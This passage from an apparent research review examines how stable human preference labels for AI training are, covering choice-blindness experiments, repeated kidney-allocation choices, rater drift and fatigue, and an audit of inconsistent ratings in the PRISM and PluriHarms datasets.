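This is strong evidence of a lasting change, because the software altered randomly chosen answers and the final measure came days after the conversation. However, people had already rated the statements again within minutes, so some may have remembered that answer and repeated it a week later. The experiments also don't show that honest surveys change people this much, because the participants were defending positions they had not taken, whereas a rater who explains an accurate label is giving reasons for a view they may already hold. Still, many labeling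 tasks ask for a written justification, and these experiments suggest that writing one could have more lasting effects than clicking an answer.

False feedback does not always have a lasting effect. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested participants in Singapore using faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that the participants' ratings changed in the short term, but Taya and colleagues found no differences two weeks after the choices. People may have less reason to remember an opinion about a stranger's face than an argument they made about schools.

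### Swapping the answer a rater chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

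Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that discussed the link with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Two language models read the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly objected to it. Some of the other justifications referred to the answer the person had originally chosen. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness, including nine who described the trick in a questionnaire afterward but had not objected at the time. Paid workers may be reluctant to tell an employer that its website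 is broken. The page also made the swap hard to notice because it did not show the two answers side by side or label the one on display as A or B.

The software recorded each choice before swapping the answers, so every label still matched what the person had clicked. The result therefore does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but do not object produce the same corrupted training data as people who miss it. That would be true if a system stored the swapped answer as the label, but ordinary labeling platforms do not swap answers.

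The experiment does show that a fluent justification is weak evidence that a rater had a firm preference, because people can write one for an answer they rejected. Developers who read justifications to check label quality should take this into account. Wu also writes that choice blindness changes preferences, but bases this on the earlier work with faces and voters. The labeling experiment could not show whether people came to prefer the answers they had defended, because nobody compared the same answers again. Adding a second session would be easy and would make the experiment much more informative.

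### Asking compared with not asking

In all of these experiments, everyone answers questions, and researchers compare different ways of answering or different feedback. In trials of the question-behavior effect, researchers ask only a randomly chosen group about their intentions, such as whether they plan to vote or give blood, and later check what everyone did, including the people who weren't asked.

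Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of such questions in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half the people not asked would give blood, an effect of that size would mean about 60% of those asked would. Reviews of trials on health behavior found much smaller effects of about 0.06 to 0.09, which would raise the 50% to between 52% and 54%. These reviews also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller still.

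These trials are the best evidence that asking a question can have an effect. They do not need a first measurement, which might also change people, and some use records of behavior instead of self-reports. But people may give blood more often without wanting to more than before, because the question may remind them of something they already wanted to do. In the earlier notation, behavior could change while V₁ still equals V₀.

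The questions also differ from those in labeling. Most people think they ought to vote or give blood, and saying they intend to gives them a commitment to live up to. A rater who says that a balanced answer about Kanye is better has not promised to do anything. The small effects in health trials therefore cannot be used to estimate how much labeling changes raters, or to set an upper limit on that change.

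### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied people who believed they were training an AI. In five experiments published in 2024, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so someone who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar to punish an unfair offer.

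Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to make offers refused unfair offers more often than participants who were not told this. They did so even when they would not face the AI later, so they were not just trying to get better offers for themselves.

At this stage, the difference could be a response shift. Someone might be willing to take $1 but not want an AI to learn that offering $1 is acceptable. Both attitudes can be sincere, and a developer might prefer to learn the second. But a model that treated the refusals as showing how people behave when they are not training anything would be wrong.

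Participants came back days later and played again, but this time they were told that their decisions would not train an AI. Those who had earlier believed they were training one still refused unfair offers more often than the other participants. A wish to teach the AI cannot easily explain the difference, unless they doubted what they were told. Treiman and colleagues attribute it to habit.

People who had grown used to refusing may have kept doing so out of habit, without coming to care more about fairness. Asking them to judge unfairness in a different setting, such as how a company should divide a bonus, would help show whether their preferences had changed or only their behavior. The experiments also compared two groups that both played the game, so the results concern the effect of what people thought their answers were for, not the effect of answering itself.

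### Ranking the evidence for lasting change

None of these experiments has both a comparison group that was not asked and a separate, later measure of preference. The altered political survey comes closest to showing that a preference can stay changed, and Treiman and colleagues' experiments most closely resemble labeling data for an AI.

| Rank | Experiment | Last measurement | Main reason for doubt |
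|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered political answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | About a week later | The change came from false feedback, not from answering honestly |
| 2 | Decisions that train an AI (Treiman and colleagues) | Days later | Habit could explain it without any change in preference |
| 3 | Payments for unknown odors (Coppin and colleagues) | A week later | Only 23 people, who paid for smells instead of comparing them |
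| 4 | Questions about intentions, compared with no questions | Varies, up to months later | Measures behavior, and the effect may be very small |
| 5 | Free choice with the choice placed last (Chen and Risen; Salti and colleagues) | Same session | The effect may fade |
| 6 | Altered election survey (Hall and colleagues) | Same session | People may have answered to match the total they had just accepted |
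| 7 | Free choice without that control (Brehm) | Usually the same session | A spread can appear when nothing has changed |
| 8 | Swapped chatbot answers (Wu) | No later measure of preference | Did not test for a lasting change |

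## Studies that put the same comparisons to the same people repeatedly

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of one choice or one conversation. Professional raters may compare answers for hours a day over several weeks, and their standards could drift as they work. Researchers can only see such drift by following the same people. The most thorough studies of this kind ask about kidney patients instead of chatbot answers, but, as in preference labeling, participants choose between two options. The researchers wanted to know whether AI systems can learn from these choices.

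### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of two studies, which recruited 82 people, each patient was described by five facts, such as the years of life they would gain and the years they had been waiting. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeated pairs.

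People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Carelessness probably explains little of this gap, since careless people would have been inconsistent on the easy pairs too. Wrong clicks don't explain it either, since the page asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

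In one hard pair, the first kidney patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 40 hours a week. The second would gain 10 years and could work 20 hours, but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Choices split almost evenly, with 53% going to the second patient. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, the average person would have given their more common answer in about 59% of the 20 showings, but the actual average was 86%. Most people were therefore applying either a stable view about who should get a kidney or a rule they had adopted for the task.

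### The larger kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. It offered participants five sessions of about 22 minutes each, an average of 45 hours apart. This time eight facts described each patient, including their past violent crimes, how much they drank and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, and six of them appeared twice in every session.

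Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results come from the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers treated the one a person chose most often as that person's usual answer. On average, people chose the other patient 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight facts, and less consistent when the advantages were more evenly divided.

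These percentages make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who chose by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average over six showings, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as usual. A departure rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance.

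People were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly tied. They were also less consistent if they weighed more facts or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The result for near ties doesn't support this, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose values never change. The closer two scores are, the more easily a random error changes the choice.

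### A decision model for each session

To find out whether people's reasons had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The model gives every fact a weight, β, and adds up the weighted differences between patients A and B:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose someone's choices in the first session imply a weight of 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.15 for each year on the waiting list. Patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, and B has waited six years longer. A's advantage is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the person chooses A about 52% of the time. By the fourth session, the weights are 0.15 and 0.05. A's advantage is now 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, and the person chooses A 77% of the time. Their answer is easier to predict because they now rely mostly on years of life gained.

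The researchers then ran each person's session models on 10,000 random pairs of patients to see how often two models chose the same patient. They corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so models fitted to two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed. But this error should be about as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart, so the decline over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement between models. It is still weak evidence, partly because the correlation mixes different people, and those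 who left longer gaps between sessions may have been less consistent from the start.

### Fewer facts or shifting weights

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median in two ways, by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how similar their session models were.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Began with relatively few facts and came to rely on fewer |
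| Steady | Different | 49 | Began with more facts and came to rely on fewer |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing their weights |

The researchers used entropy to measure how many facts people relied on. It is zero if only one fact matters and highest if all eight matter equally. Among people with steady answers, entropy fell modestly over the sessions and the most important fact gained weight.

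But entropy also rises with random error. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives the facts no weight, but a model fitted to 60 tosses will find small accidental weights on all eight facts, which looks like complicated reasoning. This probably explains part of the link between unsteady answers and using many facts. Entropy can also fall because people make fewer random errors, even if the facts matter to them as much as before.

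The evidence that 153 people kept reweighting the facts has a similar problem. Keswani and colleagues added up how far each person's weights moved between sessions. This running total can never go down, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) is unsurprising. The 153 people also decided faster than people whose answers were unsteady but whose session models were similar, so some of them may just have been less careful.

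### How well earlier answers predicted later ones

Unsteady people were harder for AI models to predict. With a small neural network trained on each person's own answers, the error rate for people who were unsteady on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were steady on both, and 11 points higher than for people who were steady on only one.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers combined. With this model, the gap between the steadiest and least steady people was only 5 points, but the model did worse than the personal networks for every group. It predicted the steadiest people 3 points worse than those who were steady on only one measure, likely because the steadiest people reliably apply their own rules, while a model trained on everyone learns something closer to an average.

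One test used a network trained on one session to predict a person's answers in later ones. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error rate started at about 14% for the steadiest people and 24% for the least steady. Among the least steady, the error rate rose as they made more comparisons after the training session. This rise was significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for those trained on the second.

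Random errors at a constant rate would limit the network's accuracy but would not make it decline, so something about the least steady people seems to have changed. Their values may have changed, but people also become harder to predict when they grow tired or careless.

Each repeated pair appeared twice in the same session, which could help separate the two explanations. If people only became more careless, their two answers within a late session should disagree about as often as answers from different late sessions. If their views changed between sessions, answers within a session should agree more often than answers from different sessions. The published measure of consistency combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

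### Whether practice changed anyone's values

The kidney study cannot show that answering caused the changes, because everyone in it answered repeatedly. A useful comparison group would have answered only in the first and last sessions, about eight days apart. If its answers had changed as much as everyone else's, the sessions in between could not have caused the changes.

Dropout is another problem. Fewer than a third of the people who started are in the results, and the later sessions include even fewer. People who judge patients by a single fact can finish quickly, so they may be more willing to return. The average number of facts used could then fall in later sessions because people with more complicated approaches had left.

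If individuals did simplify, they may have worked out what mattered most to them, become tired, or found a shortcut that earned the same $12 an hour with less effort. Keswani and colleagues discuss both learning and fatigue, and point out that the two call for different treatment. A developer should trust the later answers if people have learned what they value, and the earlier ones if they have become too tired to consider everything.

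The people who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with steady answers gave ratings that differed more from the fitted weights, apparently because they relied on few facts but still said that several mattered. If practice had convinced them that only one or two facts were important, they would presumably have said so. This favors the shortcut explanation, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

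### Learning to choose and learning what one wants

Environmental economists sometimes ask people to make a long series of choices, for example between plans for a river. They distinguish institutional learning, in which people learn how the task works, from value learning, in which they learn what they want. Both make later answers more consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show which kind occurred. Only value learning fits the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that practice reveals preferences people already had.

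Experience seems to make people's choices more stable. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) started from the view that consumers construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and develop more stable ones as they gain experience. They found that making repeated choices increased stability.

But Amir and Levav argue in *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008) that people who repeatedly face the same kind of choice may become consistent by learning how to solve it, without learning how much each attribute matters to them.

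Someone who repeatedly chooses among the same three apartments may be consistent only because of the options offered, without ever deciding how much a shorter commute is worth. For example, one apartment might be cheap, another close to work, and the third as far away as the cheap one but slightly more expensive. The third makes the cheap one look good because the cheap one is clearly better. After several rounds, the person may simply look for the apartment that is clearly better than another. They will then choose the cheap one every time, but could switch if the third option were replaced with one that makes the apartment near work look good.

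A rater could similarly learn to pick the answer that better follows the guidelines, or the one with clearer headings. A developer could check for this by changing the task, for instance by letting experienced raters talk freely with two chatbots and choose one to keep using. If practice had taught them what they value, their labels should predict that choice better than a newcomer's labels.

*asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites two conflicting results on how long constructed preferences last. Tali Sharot's study of vacation choices, which has the weaknesses described earlier, reported effects that lasted for years, while Simon et al. (2008) reported effects that faded within minutes. Simon et al. asked whether preferences formed in one decision carry over to later decisions involving the same attributes. They doubt that this would be desirable, since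 a preference improvised for one choice would then constrain many others.

### Chatbot answers judged again after three days

Direct evidence about labeling text is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had good reason to know what they wanted. Ten returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

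People preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the mismatches may not have been reversals, because the second time people could also say that the answers were about the same.

A 20% departure rate in the kidney study happens to imply the same 68% match rate. The 68% measured after three days comes from only ten people, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. It may also be too high for ordinary labeling, because the researchers selected pairs in which the two answers differed substantially. Nobody judged the same pairs again after an hour, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement arose over the three days and how much would have appeared almost immediately.

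The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on "much better" judgments. This seems reasonable, but the evidence for it includes only 29 repeated "slightly better" judgments, so the gap between 59% and 74% could be due to chance. Discarding slight preferences also removes evidence that two answers are nearly equal.

People can judge text consistently when the question is not about their taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed.

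### A jump between two batches of labels

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rater's standard can shift without anyone noticing. The study examined the phrase "rather than", which language models use heavily. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. They worked in two batches on different days, and the software showed each of them 80 items a second time without telling them.

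One annotator gave the same label to 76% of the repeated items and the other to 84%. Yet the more consistent annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The other annotator's rate was almost unchanged, at 11.5% and 11.6%.

Gradual fatigue or irritation probably doesn't explain the jump, because the annotator's rate was flat within each batch. Something may have changed between the two days. The team had analyzed the first batch by then, which could have made both annotators more alert to certain uses. The jump could also be due to chance, since a test for a rise over the whole sequence was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In a later set of items, the same annotator found only 5.0% of uses from 2026 papers annoying, so the higher standard did not last.

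A shift like this could mislead a developer who had one chatbot's answers labeled in the first batch and another's in the second. The second chatbot would look almost twice as annoying even if the two wrote equally well. Mixing both chatbots' answers in every batch largely prevents this, because a change of standard then affects both. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the same principle when they shuffled old and new papers together. Hidden repeats also help, though a rater who labels them consistently may still have changed their overall standard. Some published preference datasets contain accidental repeats, which allow similar checks on a larger scale.

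### Fatigue and changing standards

Raters speed up with practice, but not necessarily because they put in less effort. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers from 20 conversations. About half read the answers and the others listened to them. Both groups became faster, especially the readers, but their average ratings did not drift up or down. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency rather than declining effort.

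That is plausible for a task that took readers about half an hour. But people's preferences can change while the average stays the same. For example, a rater who starts rewarding short answers and penalizing long ones could have the same average as before. The experiment also provides little evidence about someone's fifth hour or third week of rating. In the kidney study, comparing the first and second halves of each session would be a simple check for fatigue. Tired people should rely on fewer facts toward the end of a session and recover by the next one, while people who have settled on a rule should keep using it.

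Raters' judgments are also affected by what they have just read. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the answer they saw or heard second about 2.6 points higher out of 100. Random ordering stops such effects from favoring one chatbot, but it doesn't help if the whole mix of answers changes during a project.

Raters' standards can shift as a chatbot improves and bad answers become rarer. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Levari and colleagues (2018), who found that when examples of a category become rare, people widen the category to include cases they would previously have left out. Warnings and incentives did not prevent this. A rater who flags harmful answers could start flagging milder ones, which would make the chatbot seem to have stopped improving. Comparisons between two answers should be less affected, because the rater only has to say which is better.

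### Liking what is familiar

Raters might also come to like a model's style because they read so much of it. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without any reward. If the effect applies to writing style, experienced raters would favor the model they know, and training on their choices would strengthen the habits they are used to.

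A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking tends to rise with repeated exposure and then fall. The Psychologist describes a study that found no effect of exposure on liking for faces, perhaps because people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on appearance alone. Most experiments repeat the same picture, word or sound, whereas a rater reads new answers that share only a style.

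In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, familiarity seemed to have the opposite effect on one annotator, who reported finding "rather than" more irritating each time they saw it and starting to notice new annoying patterns. Yet this was the annotator whose rate hardly changed between the two batches, so a rater's sense of having changed is not reliable evidence either. That annotator's rate did rise to 17.9% in the later set of items, but those came from different papers.

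If irritation builds up in this way, it creates a problem even when every label is accurate. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that raters reward such phrases because they see them in one answer at a time, while the annoyance comes from repetition. If so, a rater's first impression would be a poor guide to how a regular user feels after months with the same chatbot, and the judgment of a rater who had tired of the style might be more useful.

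None of these studies follows people who rate a chatbot's answers for more than a few days, and none tests whether raters come to favor the style of a model they read constantly. The longest, on kidney patients, lasted two weeks. Research on decisions in general has the same weakness. *The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science* reports the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson's complaint that most experiments look at immediate effects without checking whether they persist or survive repeated choices. Companies that employ the same raters for months could run such a test fairly cheaply by giving experienced and newly hired raters the same pairs of answers from familiar and unfamiliar models. They would need to randomly assign people to start early or late and track who leaves.

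## Inconsistent ratings in published preference datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had given conflicting scores to the same or similar material. They conclude that much of current RLHF mistakes noise for human values. In an earlier abstract, they only raised this as a question.

An audit like this can find answers that are unstable or depend on wording, but it can't show that asking changed anyone's preferences, because everyone in the data was asked.

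### PRISM and PluriHarms

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots, usually in six conversations each. Some conversations could be about anything, and others had to be about the person's values or something controversial. People wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to avoid anchoring. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn people rated two answers from that model. The dataset is still in use, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies chatbots tailored to individual users.

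*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts would be if a chatbot answered each one helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about today's weather, to 100, illustrated by a request for help trafficking children.

To create the PluriHarms prompts, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of these versions, most of them borderline, with at most two from the same request. Two similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness.

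Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts with a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The cutoff was 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

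### How many pairs conflict

By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

A 15-point difference is not very large. Even the stable ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* could differ by one step on a five-point scale, which is a quarter of the range, or 25 points out of 100.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a reason to prefer one.

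Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. In a robustness check with the same cutoff, they count 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 55% of those are inconsistent. The larger count probably comes from matching prompts without also matching answers. People in PRISM normally rated at least two answers to every message, so matching prompts alone would produce tens of thousands of pairs of different answers to the same message, and raters are meant to score those differently. If this explanation is right, the 56% figure is a poor measure of whether people contradict themselves.

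The PluriHarms figure also needs adjusting. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater agreed with the researchers and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. In about 82 cases, the rater scored equivalent prompts differently, and in 31, the rater scored the less harmful prompt higher. Together, these last two groups make roughly 113 real conflicts by the researchers' own standards, or 17% of the observations.

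### Different scores for identical answers

In 44 pairs from PRISM, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs by hand into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help | 10, 50 and 100 |
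| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook | 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The chatbot repeated the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | The chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure for non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which were all in the sample because their scores conflicted. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how common each category is among labels in general. They also don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. The share of identical pairs that conflicted would be only 7% if all 547 consistent pairs in PRISM were identical too, but much higher if few of them were.

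The sorting also relied heavily on the content of the exchange. The researchers counted a conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference someone might have about it. All 18 conflicts over generic exchanges were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 over subjective questions, values or writing tasks were, and the researchers take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But sorting this way makes the pattern likely whatever the raters were thinking. The researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

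The person who rated "Hello" may have consistently thought the greeting was fine but had no settled way to express that on a scale from terrible to perfect. A score of 50 could mean there was little to judge, and 100 that nothing was wrong. The score of 10 is harder to explain. Still, the same person might choose the friendly greeting over a rude one every time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider is more mentally demanding than choosing between answers and adds noise to each person's scores.

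It is also unclear how much time passed between the conflicting ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different occasions, but the survey and conversations together took 70 minutes on average. After the opening turn, people rated two answers from the same model at once, and short replies could easily be identical. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same "You're welcome" message, a reply to thanks for investment advice. That exchange must have come after the opening turn, so the two copies may well have been on the screen together. Someone who saw both at once might score one lower because they thought they were supposed to prefer one, which would be a response to the layout rather than a change of mind.

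This can't explain all three scores for "Hello", because only two answers from the same model appeared at a time. The time of each rating would help determine whether it explains the others.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms can be used to test whether wording affects ratings. Across the three pairs of differently worded items that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

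The largest gap was between one rater's scores for two prompts about a nuclear reactor. The rater gave 100 to a prompt asking for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference that depended on surface wording.

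But the average scores suggest that the two prompts did not mean the same thing to most people:

| Topic of the pair | Researchers' judgment | Average scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equivalent | 6.2 and 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Equivalent | 48.2 and 49.3 | 1.1 |
| Manipulating a reactor | Equivalent | 79.6 and 64.7 | 14.9 |
| Gaining children's trust online | Worse if the children are younger | 85.9 and 79.5 | 6.3 |
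| A story about animal abuse | Worse if more graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 | 5.9 |
| Objects used for self-injury | Worse without a stated safety purpose | 63.1 and 68.4 | 5.3 |
| Student records at a school | Worse if they include personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 | 22.7 |

The reactor prompts were meant to be equivalent, but the gap between them was more than twice as large as the gap in three of the four pairs that were meant to differ. Someone who knows little about reactors may think maximizing power is an efficiency problem and ignoring alarms is sabotage, while an engineer might see the same danger in both. If the raters read the prompts as a non-expert would, they were responding to what they thought the request meant, much like the people who supported the Monetary Control Act because of its name.

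The two app prompts also differ, in that one specifies that the weaknesses will not be exploited and the other asks for detailed steps. Some raters probably cared more about the disclaimer and others about the professional setting, since 22% of them gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart even though the averages were almost equal. These differences mostly cancel out across raters for the app pair but not for the reactor pair, so a model trained on the scores would learn that one version of the reactor prompt is more dangerous.

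A stronger test would also repeat some prompts word for word, to show how much of the 16.7% is due to the change of wording. If 15% of people also changed their ratings by more than 30 points when they rated the same prompt again, wording would explain very little of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with 15 people and two pairs of prompts, one of which showed a significant difference in average scores (p = 0.025). They report an average shift of 17.7 points across the two pairs, but also that only about 13% of participants (two people) moved by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, and a sample of 15 is too small to settle the question.

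### Why "consistent" raters saw more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors don't cancel out, because less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This analysis measures inconsistency in a completely different way from the pairs. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme, provided the person had rated at least five prompts on it:

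inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's scores

A ratio of 1 means that someone's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores for prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues designed theirs to. Their instructions to the model that wrote the prompts include an example that ranges from asking how pin tumbler locks work to asking how to pick one without leaving a trace. Scoring these two prompts 5 and 90 is a sensible use of the scale, but it raises a rater's inconsistency ratio, while giving 90 to every prompt about locks lowers it. The ratio therefore partly measures whether people judge prompts by topic or by what each prompt asks for.

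Another possible problem is that people's scores have less room to vary when they are already high. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 when scores average 50, but only 30 when they average 90. Dividing by each person's baseline corrects for some of this, though not evenly across themes.

Suppose a lenient rater scores three prompts on a mild theme at 10, 30 and 50, and three on a serious theme at 50, 70 and 90. For each theme, the ratio of the variance within the theme to the variance of all six scores is 0.50. A stricter rater judges the prompts the same way but adds 30 points to each score, up to a maximum of 100. Their scores are 40, 60 and 80 on the mild theme and 80, 100 and 100 on the serious one, so the ratios become 0.73 and 0.24. If most themes in the data were serious, strict raters would look more consistent only because their scores were capped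 at 100. The researchers could check this by simulating raters who differ only in strictness.

Carelessness could also produce the correlation. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 and have a ratio near 1. If attentive people score most prompts above 50, as they did for nine of the 14 prompts in the seven pairs, a careless rater will look both inconsistent and lenient. In that case Ghafouri and colleagues would be right that the errors don't cancel out, but the careless raters' low scores would not reflect permissive views.

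### What filtering does to the verdicts

Many developers collect only a few labels per item. To simulate this, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The detailed results suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The paper also says that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

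Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts. When raters are almost evenly split on a prompt, randomly dropping 50 of 100 typically moves the share who call it harmful by about five percentage points, enough to change a close result. Close results should be common in PluriHarms, since 64% of the prompts were chosen from the three middle levels of harm. Comparing the filter with many random halves of the raters would show how many of the 17 changes to attribute to consistency.

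Even if the filter's effect is larger than chance, the new verdicts may not be better. The filter mostly removes people who gave lower harm scores, and some of them may sincerely think that a chatbot should answer more questions. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio, so the filter would probably not exclude any one demographic group, but it would still give more weight to people with stricter views. A developer could reduce this problem by removing raters who score identical prompts inconsistently, then checking whether the remaining raters are stricter.

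### Whether inattention explains the conflicts

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters were bored or in a hurry. They say that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. They also say that the inconsistencies are related to wording and content, which would not happen if people were merely careless.

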